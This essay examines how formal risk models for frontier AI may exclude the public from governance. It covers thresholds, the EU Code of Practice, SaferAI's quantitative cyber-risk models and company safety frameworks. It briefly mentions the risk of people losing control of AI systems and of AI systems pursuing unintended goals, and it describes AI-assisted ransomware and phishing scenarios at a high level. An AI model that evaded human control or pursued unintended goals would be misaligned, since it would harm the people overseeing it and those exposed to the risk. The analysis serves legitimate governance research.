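# How formal risk models can exclude the public from the governance of advanced AI

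## What formal risk models are and whom they may exclude

A formal risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, usually with estimates of the harm's likelihood and severity. Engineers have used such models for decades to judge nuclear plants and aircraft. Governments and AI companies now want them for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, along with numerical limits and technical standards for deciding when a system is safe enough to release.

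Critics of the move toward formal risk models worry about who takes part in decisions about AI. Almost anyone could suffer if an AI system helped somebody build a weapon or bring down a hospital network, but few people have the training to read a probability model, the time to study it, or access to it. If the decision to release a system depends on such a model, specialists can end up deciding how much danger people should live with, and for whose benefit, as though this political choice were a calculation.

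### The basic terms, at a school crossing

Suppose a town wants to know whether the road outside a school is safe to cross. The *hazard* is the traffic, which could cause harm even if it never does. *Likelihood* is the chance that it causes harm in a given period, and *severity* is how bad that harm would be, from a bruise to a death. A traffic engineer counts 40,000 crossings by children a year. She estimates that a child steps out without looking in one crossing out of 100, and that in one out of 10,000 of those cases a car is too close to stop. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.04 collisions a year, or one in 25 years. If half of all collisions kill or badly injure the child, the town should expect one such accident every 50 years. These steps and numbers make up a *risk model*. *Formalisation* is turning the loose question "is this road safe?" into variables she can multiply.

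To decide what to do about this result, the town council needs a *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk it will accept. If that is one death or serious injury in 100 years, the road is too dangerous. But nobody can observe a one-in-100-years rate directly, so the council will probably set a *threshold* on something it can measure, such as installing a traffic light once more than 300 cars an hour pass at school time. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the same distinction for safety engineering in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, where a tolerance is the amount of risk a society or a person will withstand, and a threshold is the level of exposure above which somebody must act. AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop.

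Risk models depend on value judgements made before any calculation. The usual formula is probability times impact, and Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, points out that it presupposes a decision about which outcomes are undesirable. The engineer who counted collisions left out the children whose parents drive them to school because the road frightens them. Fry also relays a list, by the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, of the tasks in any risk-based regime: define to whom or what the risk exists, decide what level is tolerable, assess the risk, sort risks into categories, and tie those categories to the regulator's institutions and resources. The first two tasks require value judgements that even a good engineer cannot replace with measurement.

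### Why AI governance is turning to risk models

Companies currently test mostly what their systems can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best practice among leading developers is to use capability thresholds to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and that they often omit the safety margin that regulatory documents demand.

Capability tests are a poor measure of risk, though. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 specialists to argue that such tests can show that a capability exists but not how probable or how large the resulting harm would be. Whether a system that writes malicious software causes more damage depends on who wants to attack, which targets are weak and how defenders respond. A risk model combines these factors into a path from capability to harm, with an estimate for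 each step.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, unless mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. The phrase does not specify who decides what is intolerable, and in practice the companies were left to define the thresholds themselves. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they also intended to define thresholds.

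The EU has since addressed method in more detail. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, to assess and mitigate that risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The measure on modelling does not specify what the state of the art is, and Jackson and colleagues report that specialists have no consensus on it. The Code also does not require numerical estimates. A signatory may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros. So for now a company can probably comply with an assessment much less rigorous than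 those used in nuclear engineering. But because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods, signatories will have to use quantitative modelling if it becomes the norm.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in the Act either way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show compliance by other means and that the rules cover new models released from 2 August 2025. It adds that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order recalls. On that timetable, the Commission had held these powers for about two months by early October 2026.

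In the United States, state laws impose the duties. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk" and to publish their assessments and mitigation plans, where "catastrophic risk" means a risk that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

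Jackson and colleagues find that the EU rules, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all leave the method of assessment largely undefined. Whoever defines that method will decide in large part what counts as an adequate assessment.

### Three forms of exclusion

Parents could lack a say over the school crossing in three different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The simplest form of exclusion is *absence*, where the council never asks the public. The EU Code allows this. It lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations as the last of eight examples of how a company may gather background information, and a company can comply without them. Dialogue with affected stakeholders is likewise an optional example of monitoring after release. For the teams that test models, however, the Code suggests qualifications such as a PhD, a published evaluation method or three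 years' work in the field.

Risk studies can also underrepresent experts from some regions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel answers in several rounds, with 272 experts on AI risk. Of the 211 whose region the study gives, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. An expert panel leaves out lay people by design, which is not a flaw, but the regional gap is harder to defend if anyone treats the panel's priorities as the world's.

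People can also be present on an *unequal footing*. The council holds a hearing, and the engineer shows her spreadsheet. A father thinks that "one in 10,000" is far too low, but he can't contest the figure when he speaks because he has no traffic counts and no free evening to find out where it came from. Unver (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, describes AI governance similarly, with participation typically stopping at consultation, if it happens at all, and technical complexity and gaps in knowledge and power hindering deliberation.

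Formalisation contributes most directly to this second kind of exclusion, because it can put an argument in notation that only one side can read. A board that decides on instinct behind closed doors leaves people out just as thoroughly, so it would be odd to blame the public's absence on mathematics.

Finally, a *closed agenda* can exclude people even when they can challenge the figures. The parents hire their own engineer, find a mistake and win the argument about the figure. But the council decided a year earlier to send lorries past the school, and the hearing covers only the timing of a traffic light. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, sees the same pattern in proposals for controlling AI, most of which address how to deploy it responsibly but not whether to deploy it at all in a field such as child protection. The AI Act's list of banned uses is a narrow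 exception.

A model's scope can also keep issues off the agenda. Jackson and colleagues discuss only catastrophic misuse (cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and parts of the risk that people lose control of AI systems. They exclude job losses and algorithmic bias. This limit is sensible for a research paper, but if a regulator adopted it, the model would have no variable for job losses that a person worried about her job could dispute.

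Companies may also set the limit of acceptable risk before they involve outsiders. Under the Code, each company describes and justifies its own criteria for accepting risk. It must also state whether outside input influences its decision to proceed, but it can apparently answer no. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer it rated had asked the public what levels of risk were acceptable. One rating shows little about the industry, but it is the kind of evidence to look for when judging whether the public was excluded.

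### Who the outsiders are, and what taking part means

"The public" covers several groups with different claims. An *affected party* bears the consequences of a decision, with or without a formal role in making it. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025), an opinion piece on EU policy, gives the example of Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authorities ordered her to repay €30,000 after an algorithmic system they relied on wrongly flagged her for childcare-benefit fraud. *Organised interest groups*, such as the industry association DigitalEurope and the civil-society network European Digital Rights, have staff, lawyers and settled positions. The *general public* is everybody else, most of whom have never formed a view on AI risk.

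Including one of these groups does not substitute for including another. A digital-rights lawyer may know the AI Act far better than Manuputty, but Manuputty did not choose the lawyer to speak for her, and neither of them is representative of citizens in general. For the catastrophic risks that most concern AI developers, the affected parties and the general public are nearly the same people, since a pandemic or a power grid failure could harm anyone.

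Public participation also takes different forms. *Consultation* means asking people for comments that the decision-maker is free to disregard. *Deliberation* means that informed participants exchange reasons before they reach a judgement. Neither by itself gives participants power over the outcome, so a ministry can shelve a citizens' panel's advice even if the panel deliberated well. *The Last Vote* (2025) separates these forms by risk level, proposing public comment periods and hearings for low-risk uses of AI, citizen panels and workshops for medium-risk uses, and binding co-governance for high-risk uses. Under co-governance, stakeholder groups share formal authority over the decision, including veto rights.

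### Why exclusion might matter

One reason is legitimacy, which political theorists divide into *input legitimacy*, which comes from participation and representation, and *output legitimacy*, which comes from good results. Unver judges that the AI Act does more for output legitimacy than for input legitimacy, because it makes systems safer while expert bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw unexpected support from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that in a democratic society the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk, and he saw decision-making by experts as a sign of autocracy. He did not oppose nuclear power, so his view is hard to dismiss as hostility to technology.

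Whether a risk is fair to the people who bear it is a separate question. One accident in 50 years is an average for the whole town, but children who walk to school bear all of the risk, while drivers get the faster road. Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the principle that people who take part in, use or are affected by an activity should control it, but concedes that nobody can say exactly who is affected by a given AI system, and that states are very unlikely to give non-citizens votes, however exposed they are.

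Exclusion may also make the analysis worse. If the engineer did her count on dry days, she missed that children run for the bus when it rains, which parents could have told her. *The Last Vote* argues more generally that affected communities have evidence from experience that audits and simulations cannot capture. This argument is convincing for harms that are already happening, like the Dutch accusations, but weaker for events that nobody has lived through, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Even then, a nurse or a water engineer could correct a modeller's assumptions about how people behave in an emergency.

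Fry distinguishes risk from uncertainty and argues that, for some AI systems, both the harms and their probabilities are unknown and cannot be calculated. To the extent that Fry is right, specialists' estimates rest more on judgement than on data, which weakens the case for leaving them to specialists alone. Lay people may know even less, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens' bodies can hear expert witnesses, provided that the experts compete, since otherwise they capture the body.

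### The case for formal models

Formal models may nonetheless serve outsiders better than vague commitments. Jackson and colleagues cite the phrase "meaningful uplift" to makers of biological weapons as an example of wording too loose to enforce consistently. A company that promises to avoid such uplift can nearly always claim to have kept its word. If it commits instead to a stated probability and severity of harm, its critics have something to check. The specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also warned that broad participation, though it may add legitimacy, can make agreement harder and create openings for strategic pressure.

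Even some strong critics of expert rule want numerical risk thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking decisions about tolerable risk away from democratic institutions. Yet they defend the established thresholds of nuclear and defence engineering, and argue that vague new safety language lets companies avoid them.

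## How an AI risk model is built and where judgement enters

Building a risk model for AI takes six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, split each one into causal stages, gather evidence, ask specialists for estimates, combine those estimates and report how uncertain the result is. Each step needs its own expertise and involves a choice that expertise can't settle.

The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the first attempts to go through all six. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals break in through internet-facing software, lock the company's data, and demand money both to unlock it and to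 keep it private.

### Choosing the scenarios

A cyberattack needs an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues sort attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and combine these with existing lists of targets and methods. This gives 560 combinations, too many to model in detail. To narrow them down, they drop implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, favour kinds of attack that have happened before, and look for cases where AI would help the attacker. For the cyber study, they consulted four cybersecurity specialists several times before choosing nine scenarios.

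This pruning requires people who know how real attackers behave. The list also determines whose losses the model counts, and knowledge of attackers doesn't help with that choice. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths, but they measure harm only in dollars, "for simplicity". Their targets are all sectors, such as health care, energy and defence, so households, which lose money to online fraud, are not a category.

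Murray and colleagues concede that the selection also leans towards attacks that have happened before. Specialists have suggested that AI could bring new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-powered worm. Murray and colleagues reply that such cases probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the 12 months the models cover. That may be right, but nobody can check it against past data, because the cases are new.

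The largest choice of this kind is scope, which modellers decide before they draw up any list. Jackson and colleagues exclude labour displacement and algorithmic bias in a footnote, giving no reason beyond the focus of their paper. They don't argue that these harms matter less, and they note that some of their questions about method may also apply to them. Murray and colleagues have a more technical reason for a similar limit. Their method traces harm through a definite sequence of events, and they don't claim that it suits diffuse risks that build up through knock-on effects, such as labour market disruption.

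The technical reason for leaving harms out of a model is a good one for job losses, because mass unemployment has no single starting event from which to trace a path. It is much weaker for algorithmic bias. When a tax office wrongly accuses people of fraud, auditors can count its decisions and measure the error rate and the harm to each person. That should be easier to model than sabotage by a foreign state, so modellers who leave bias out are choosing to study something else.

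### Splitting a scenario into steps

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 40 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $300,000. That gives 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $30 million in damage a year. If AI lets each group make twice as many attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the damage triples to $90 million, although neither change looks dramatic by itself.

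Murray and colleagues then break down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and taking data out. They keep only the steps whose failure would stop the attack, so the attack works only if every remaining step works. The approach resembles the fault trees of nuclear engineering, which start from an accident and work back to its causes. It requires expertise in this kind of analysis and knowledge of how intrusions unfold.

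Finer steps are easier for a specialist to estimate and for a modeller to match to a specific test of AI ability. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts estimating small pieces may each picture a different mechanism, so the combined pieces may describe an attack that could never happen. Their models also leave out routes that nobody thought to include, which they admit is a simplification.

The non-technical choice here is where to end the chain of events. A ransomware scenario can stop at the company's own financial losses, or it can continue to the customers whose records the criminals publish and the staff who miss a month's pay. An engineer can model either version, so the choice depends on whose losses the decision-maker thinks matter.

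### Gathering evidence

Next the modellers need a baseline, the risk that would exist without AI. Murray and colleagues built theirs from police and government data, security companies' reports and the trade press, and had a specialist review each baseline model. To estimate how much risk AI adds, they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair.

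Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or passwords. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that an AI system's skill at hacking gives some indication of its skill at deception. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of attack that ordinary people are most likely to face.

Data about past incidents also has gaps. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about selective reporting, widely differing estimates of damage, and the difficulty of telling whether AI played any part in an attack. These are problems for incident analysts and test designers, but how to treat a harm that nobody has measured is a different sort of problem. Leaving the harm out amounts to setting it at zero, while a guess is easy to criticise. A rule that excludes harms without data favours a bank, which has staff who log every breach,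 over a pensioner who may tell nobody about losing $400 to a fraudster.

### Asking specialists for numbers

A benchmark score doesn't translate directly into a probability of harm, so the modellers use *expert elicitation*, a structured method for getting estimates from specialists where data are lacking. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to build a certain piece of malware if it had an AI system that could solve a given task but nothing harder. Each specialist gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The specialists then discuss their answers and estimate again.

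The ransomware model has ten factors, each assessed at five levels of AI ability, so every specialist had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers estimate that the work takes weeks or months, spread out so that people can fit it around their jobs. Few people outside a university, a security company or a think tank could spare that much time, even if invited.

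The answers were also less reliable than the procedure might suggest. One specialist's figure was a third of the baseline for the same factor, which would mean that AI makes attackers much less effective. Murray and colleagues also checked whether specialists whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The match ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that experts may also overrate a danger because it has recently been in the news.

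Human specialists estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

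Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert, and that decision can't be made with statistics. All nine people on the human panel came from cybersecurity. That is the right background for judging whether an intrusion will succeed, but less obviously the right one for judging what it will cost. The owner of a small company that has been through an intrusion might estimate the cost better.

### Combining the numbers

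To combine the estimates, a computer picks one specialist at random, draws a value for each factor from that specialist's range, and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damages. Murray and colleagues give every specialist the same chance of selection. This choice is not neutral, because it gives a careless estimator as much influence as a careful one. Weighting specialists by past accuracy would be fairer in principle, but it requires a record of their predictions about AI-assisted attacks, and hardly anyone has one yet.

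The factors also depend on each other, which is a harder problem. If an attack has five independent steps that each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). If one AI skill drives all five steps, so that they succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, even though the estimate for each step is the same.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They do not model other links, such as that more criminals may try an attack once it becomes easier.

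The number of possible links between parameters grows quickly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n parameters, so five parameters give 10 pairs and ten give 45. The ransomware model has ten, so a specialist who had finished the 50 estimates would face 45 more questions about how each pair moves together. Those questions would still not cover links among three or more parameters.

Fewer people can therefore take part as a model becomes more complex. A parent at the school crossing could probably dispute a single estimate, such as how often children run into the road. To dispute the relationship between two estimates, she would have to say how one should change when the other does, and then work out whether the result changes enough to matter. For a model with 45 such pairs, even most cybersecurity specialists would need a statistician's help.

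Simpler models are easier for outsiders to follow, and modellers have their own reasons to like them. Participants in the workshop doubted that more detail is worth having when data are so poor, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. A model with fewer parameters may be no less reliable. But somebody must decide which details to drop, and a detail that hardly affects the total may matter a great deal to a few people.

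### Reporting the uncertainty

In the human specialists' estimates for the ransomware scenario, a few very bad outcomes pulled the average above the range that held the middle half of the results. A company could therefore look fairly safe by reporting the median or dangerous by reporting the average, without misstating the results in either case.

A statistician can explain how a risk model's summary figures differ, but choosing which one to put at the top of a report depends on which mistake would be worse. If the figure is too low, the public bears the damage, while if it is too high, the developer may hold back a useful product unnecessarily. Setting a limit on acceptable risk requires the same judgement.

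Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They also expect their method to understate the total risk where rare, extreme losses dominate. Jackson and colleagues add that many models give a lower bound on risk because they cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can help to decide which defence to buy first, but it can't show that a system is safe.

### Scenarios or a network

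The main alternative to SaferAI's method starts from the threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables and their dependencies in which the probabilities change as evidence arrives. Its case study is phishing. In a simple invented example, arrows would run to "employee clicks the link" from both "AI writes a convincing message" and "company filters its mail". A table would give the chance of a click for each of the four combinations of those two variables. If a new test showed that AI messages had become more convincing, the probability of a click would change, and so would the probability of anything that depends on it.

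Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network for their calculations, so the two methods differ mainly in what the diagram is for. In SaferAI's models, it follows one attack from start to finish and ends with a figure in dollars a year. In the network proposal, it maps the conditions, including defences, that together determine whether a threat crosses a threshold at which somebody must act, for example by pausing a release or ordering an audit. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom worked on one proposal or the other, do not favour either method and expect different questions to need different models.

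A scenario is probably easier for a non-specialist to follow because it tells events in order, but it leaves out any event that nobody thought to list. A network shows dependencies that a story can hide, and readers can quickly see that it includes defences. But its probabilities sit in tables that grow fast. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are hard to use for modelling an attacker and a defender who keep reacting to each other.

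The non-technical choice also depends on the type of model. With scenarios, modellers mainly choose which attacks represent all the others. For a network, they must decide which variables to include in the diagram and what counts as crossing the threshold.

### Two measures and one budget

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. A government can afford only one of two measures against AI-assisted cybercrime. Measure A protects the payment system and cuts the yearly chance of an attack costing $50 billion from 0.2% to 0.1%. Measure B helps banks stop AI-written scams and prevents 150,000 frauds a year that would each have cost somebody $400.

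The expected saving from A is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. B saves 150,000 times $400, or $60 million. The better option depends on the rule for comparing them.

| Rule | Measure A | Measure B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only catastrophes | $50m | $0 | A |
| Count all expected dollars | $50m | $60m | B |
| Give catastrophic losses 1.5 times the weight | $75m | $60m | A |
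| Count all dollars, with the lowest estimate of A's effect | $25m | $60m | B |
| Count all dollars, with the highest estimate of A's effect | $100m | $60m | A |

If the model covers only catastrophes, it gives B no value. The losses from all 150,000 frauds together would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, for instance. A minister who asked for a ranking from such a model would see A ranked higher and might never learn that B was an option.

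If both kinds of loss count equally, B is worth $10 million more than A. But there are reasonable arguments for giving a catastrophe extra weight. A $50 billion attack could bankrupt firms and stop wages for weeks, which 150,000 separate frauds would not do. Any weight above 1.2 makes A worth more than B, and at 1.5 A is worth $75 million. No experiment could show whether the right weight is 1.1 or 1.3. People who have lost their savings to a scammer might want extra weight for losses that fall on the poor. With the catastrophe weight at 1.5, a weight of more than 1.25 on B's savings would make B worth more again.

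The last two rows depend on evidence. Suppose a panel of specialists estimates that A cuts the yearly chance of the attack by between 0.05 and 0.2 percentage points. A saves $25 million at the bottom of that range and $100 million at the top, where it removes the danger entirely. B remains the better buy unless the cut exceeds 0.12 points. Better data might eventually show whether it does, but could not determine the scope or the weight.

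Jackson and colleagues hope that models that produce different estimates of a risk's size may still identify the same remedy as best. That would be useful where it holds, but in this example the ranking of remedies changes.

### Cremer and Kemp on hidden values

The best-known complaint that risk analysis hides moral choices comes from the study of human extinction and global catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field's definitions and tools carry the values of a small group. They call these values the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that humans should explore becoming something better than human, that total well-being in the universe is what counts, and that effects on the far future usually matter most.

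Cremer and Kemp first criticise the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the greatest feasible control over nature. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major new technology is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

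Later definitions sound more neutral. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines the catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and wants to leave deciding what that potential is to a long period of reflection after the danger has passed. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to our potential without first deciding what it is. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because its values are visible and readers can reject them, whereas researchers who use abstract wording can bring in values without noticing.

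Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. Bostrom concluded that if the outcome includes enormous numbers of future people, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs saving a billion lives today. The multiplication is correct, but the answer depends on how much value we assign to people who may never exist, and on probabilities that nobody can check. Cremer and Kemp warn that moral preferences can in this way be "made to appear objective by numbers".

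An earlier version of the paper, by Cremer and Kemp (2021), drew sharp replies after Cremer announced it in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post to effective altruists, whose movement funds much of this research. One commenter wrote that the paper was poorly argued, covered too much, asserted claims with a citation or two, and ignored answers the other side had already given. The commenter also objected that it didn't mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This last objection is serious because people who don't exist yet can't vote, so letting today's public choose the values also settles whose interests count.

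A commenter in the same thread disputed the claim that a future without industry is abhorrent only on some views of human potential. The commenter argued that such a future could mean that nearly half of all children die, and that few people would call that a matter of taste. A defender of the paper replied that some moral codes accept such a future and others don't, which was the authors' point. The objection shows that some of the supposedly niche values have wide support, but it doesn't show that a definition should leave them unstated.

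Much of the paper's argument does not apply to the AI models described here. SaferAI's models look one year ahead and measure harm in dollars, so vast future populations play no part in them. However, the mechanism that Cremer and Kemp describe is still present. The definition of "catastrophic" determined the choice between A and B before any calculation, yet the $0 in the table looks as objective as every other figure.

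### Does writing the model down expose the choices?

Defenders of formal models can reply that an official who announces that A "feels more urgent" has also chosen a scope, a weight and a probability, but has given nobody a figure to dispute. If the model is written down, a critic can work out that A needs a cut of more than 0.12 points to beat B, and can ask for the evidence. Murray and colleagues make this case for their own work, saying they published specific numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

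Before sending one of their models to a reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of its twelve probabilities and the written reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. One test with one reviewer doesn't prove much, but it is hard to see how anyone could run such a test on a judgement that a committee never put into words.

The criticisms in this section also support the defenders' case. Anyone can object that SaferAI counts harm only in dollars, or that one human panel estimated only one of the nine scenarios, because the modellers disclosed both facts. Cremer and Kemp are closer to the defenders' position than their paper's title might suggest. They hold that risk analysis will always involve values, and they want more precise definitions and openly stated assumptions.

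The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to calculation when outsiders distrust them. An elite with secure authority can rely on its own judgement, while a vulnerable one adopts rules that seem to leave it no discretion. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose cost-benefit analysis of dams and flood defences grew stricter as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. French state engineers also used calculation, but their higher standing left them more room for judgement.

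Porter's history supports both sides of the argument. Calculation restrained the Corps, since its opponents could check the figures and complain when it bent its own rules. But those opponents were large organisations with their own experts, and a family about to lose its farm to a reservoir could not do the same. Numbers also let officials present a political decision as the result of arithmetic. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they will adopt formal models as distrust of the companies grows, and design those models mainly to satisfy the critics who can harm them most.

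So the defenders are right about whatever the modellers write down, at least for readers who can get hold of the model and follow it. Access is a separate problem, because the workshop favoured tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. The defenders' argument is weakest for choices that the model doesn't record. A reader who thinks the cut of 0.1 percentage points is too optimistic can challenge that number, but if the model covers only catastrophes, a reader who cares about fraud victims has nothing to challenge except perhaps a footnote about scope.

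Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models built on different assumptions, because differences in the results show which assumptions matter most. This could expose hidden choices, but only if the models differ in those choices. If five teams each built a model that counted only catastrophes, all five models would assign measure B a value of zero.

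## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose a risk model estimates that releasing an AI system would create a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The developer might call that risk low and a nurse might call it outrageous, even if they agreed on every step of the calculation. To decide whether to release the system, someone has to compare the estimate with a limit on acceptable risk, which the model can't provide.

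*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls for companies and regulators to state limits on acceptable risk directly. In its example, the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Cybersecurity data can't determine X and Y, because those values depend on how much danger the system's benefits are worth and on who gets those benefits.

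Risk managers have standard techniques for choosing a limit, but these involve value judgements too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists *risk bearing capacity*, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This is a sensible basis for deciding how much a company should borrow, but a poor one for deciding how much danger other people should face, because the company may survive an accident that kills them. European transport regulators instead require that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This protects passengers better, provided that the existing risk was acceptable.

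### Limits hidden in test scores

AI companies rarely state a limit on risk. They set capability thresholds, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that these can imply a risk tolerance.

In an invented example, a company tests whether its system can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Using a risk model, the company estimates that the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is one in 1,000 if the system passes 60% of the tests, and one in 200 if it passes 80%. That is one expected death a year at 60% and five at 80%. If the company promises extra safeguards only above 80%, it has decided that four more expected deaths a year don't justify adding them at 60%, but its published policy would include only the test score.

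A critic who had the risk model could work out this tolerance. Without it, she can only argue about whether 80% sounds high. The company may not know the tolerance either, because it can pick a test score without estimating how many deaths might result.

Koessler and colleagues nonetheless want companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because risk is harder to estimate reliably. Their concern is fair, since SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed widely about the ransomware scenario, whereas anyone with access can repeat a capability test. But Koessler and colleagues want each company to first decide how much risk it would accept and use that figure to help set the capability threshold. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to define the underlying limit.

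Companies' thresholds vary so widely that third parties struggle to compare companies or verify whether a system has crossed a threshold, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Jackson and colleagues reported in January 2026 that nobody had published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds based on expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, and on the observed pace of AI progress for systems that automate AI research. Common thresholds would make companies easier to compare, but somebody would still have to choose how much expected harm is too much. Thresholds based on the pace of progress don't specify an amount of harm.

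### What the companies have written down

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds in its *Issue Brief* as showing when a developer must do more "to avoid unacceptable outcomes". SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed check on how companies define those outcomes. The researchers scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the high standard only partly explains the low scores.

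The companies did particularly badly on risk tolerance, where all 12 scored below 25%. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, though several described the outcomes they want to prevent.

| Company | Limit in its framework | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure | The probability it would accept, and any limit for loss of control |
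| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The probability it would accept |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | The probability it would accept |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of either term, and any acceptance criteria for AI systems that pursue unintended goals |

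xAI's figures look precise, but they cover only severity. No developer can promise that the chance of 100 deaths is zero, so xAI must accept some probability, and its text is as compatible with one in ten as with one in ten million. The companies also draw the line in different places. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's figure and fall short of OpenAI's. Either figure may be defensible, but SaferAI found no company that documented how it set its tolerance.

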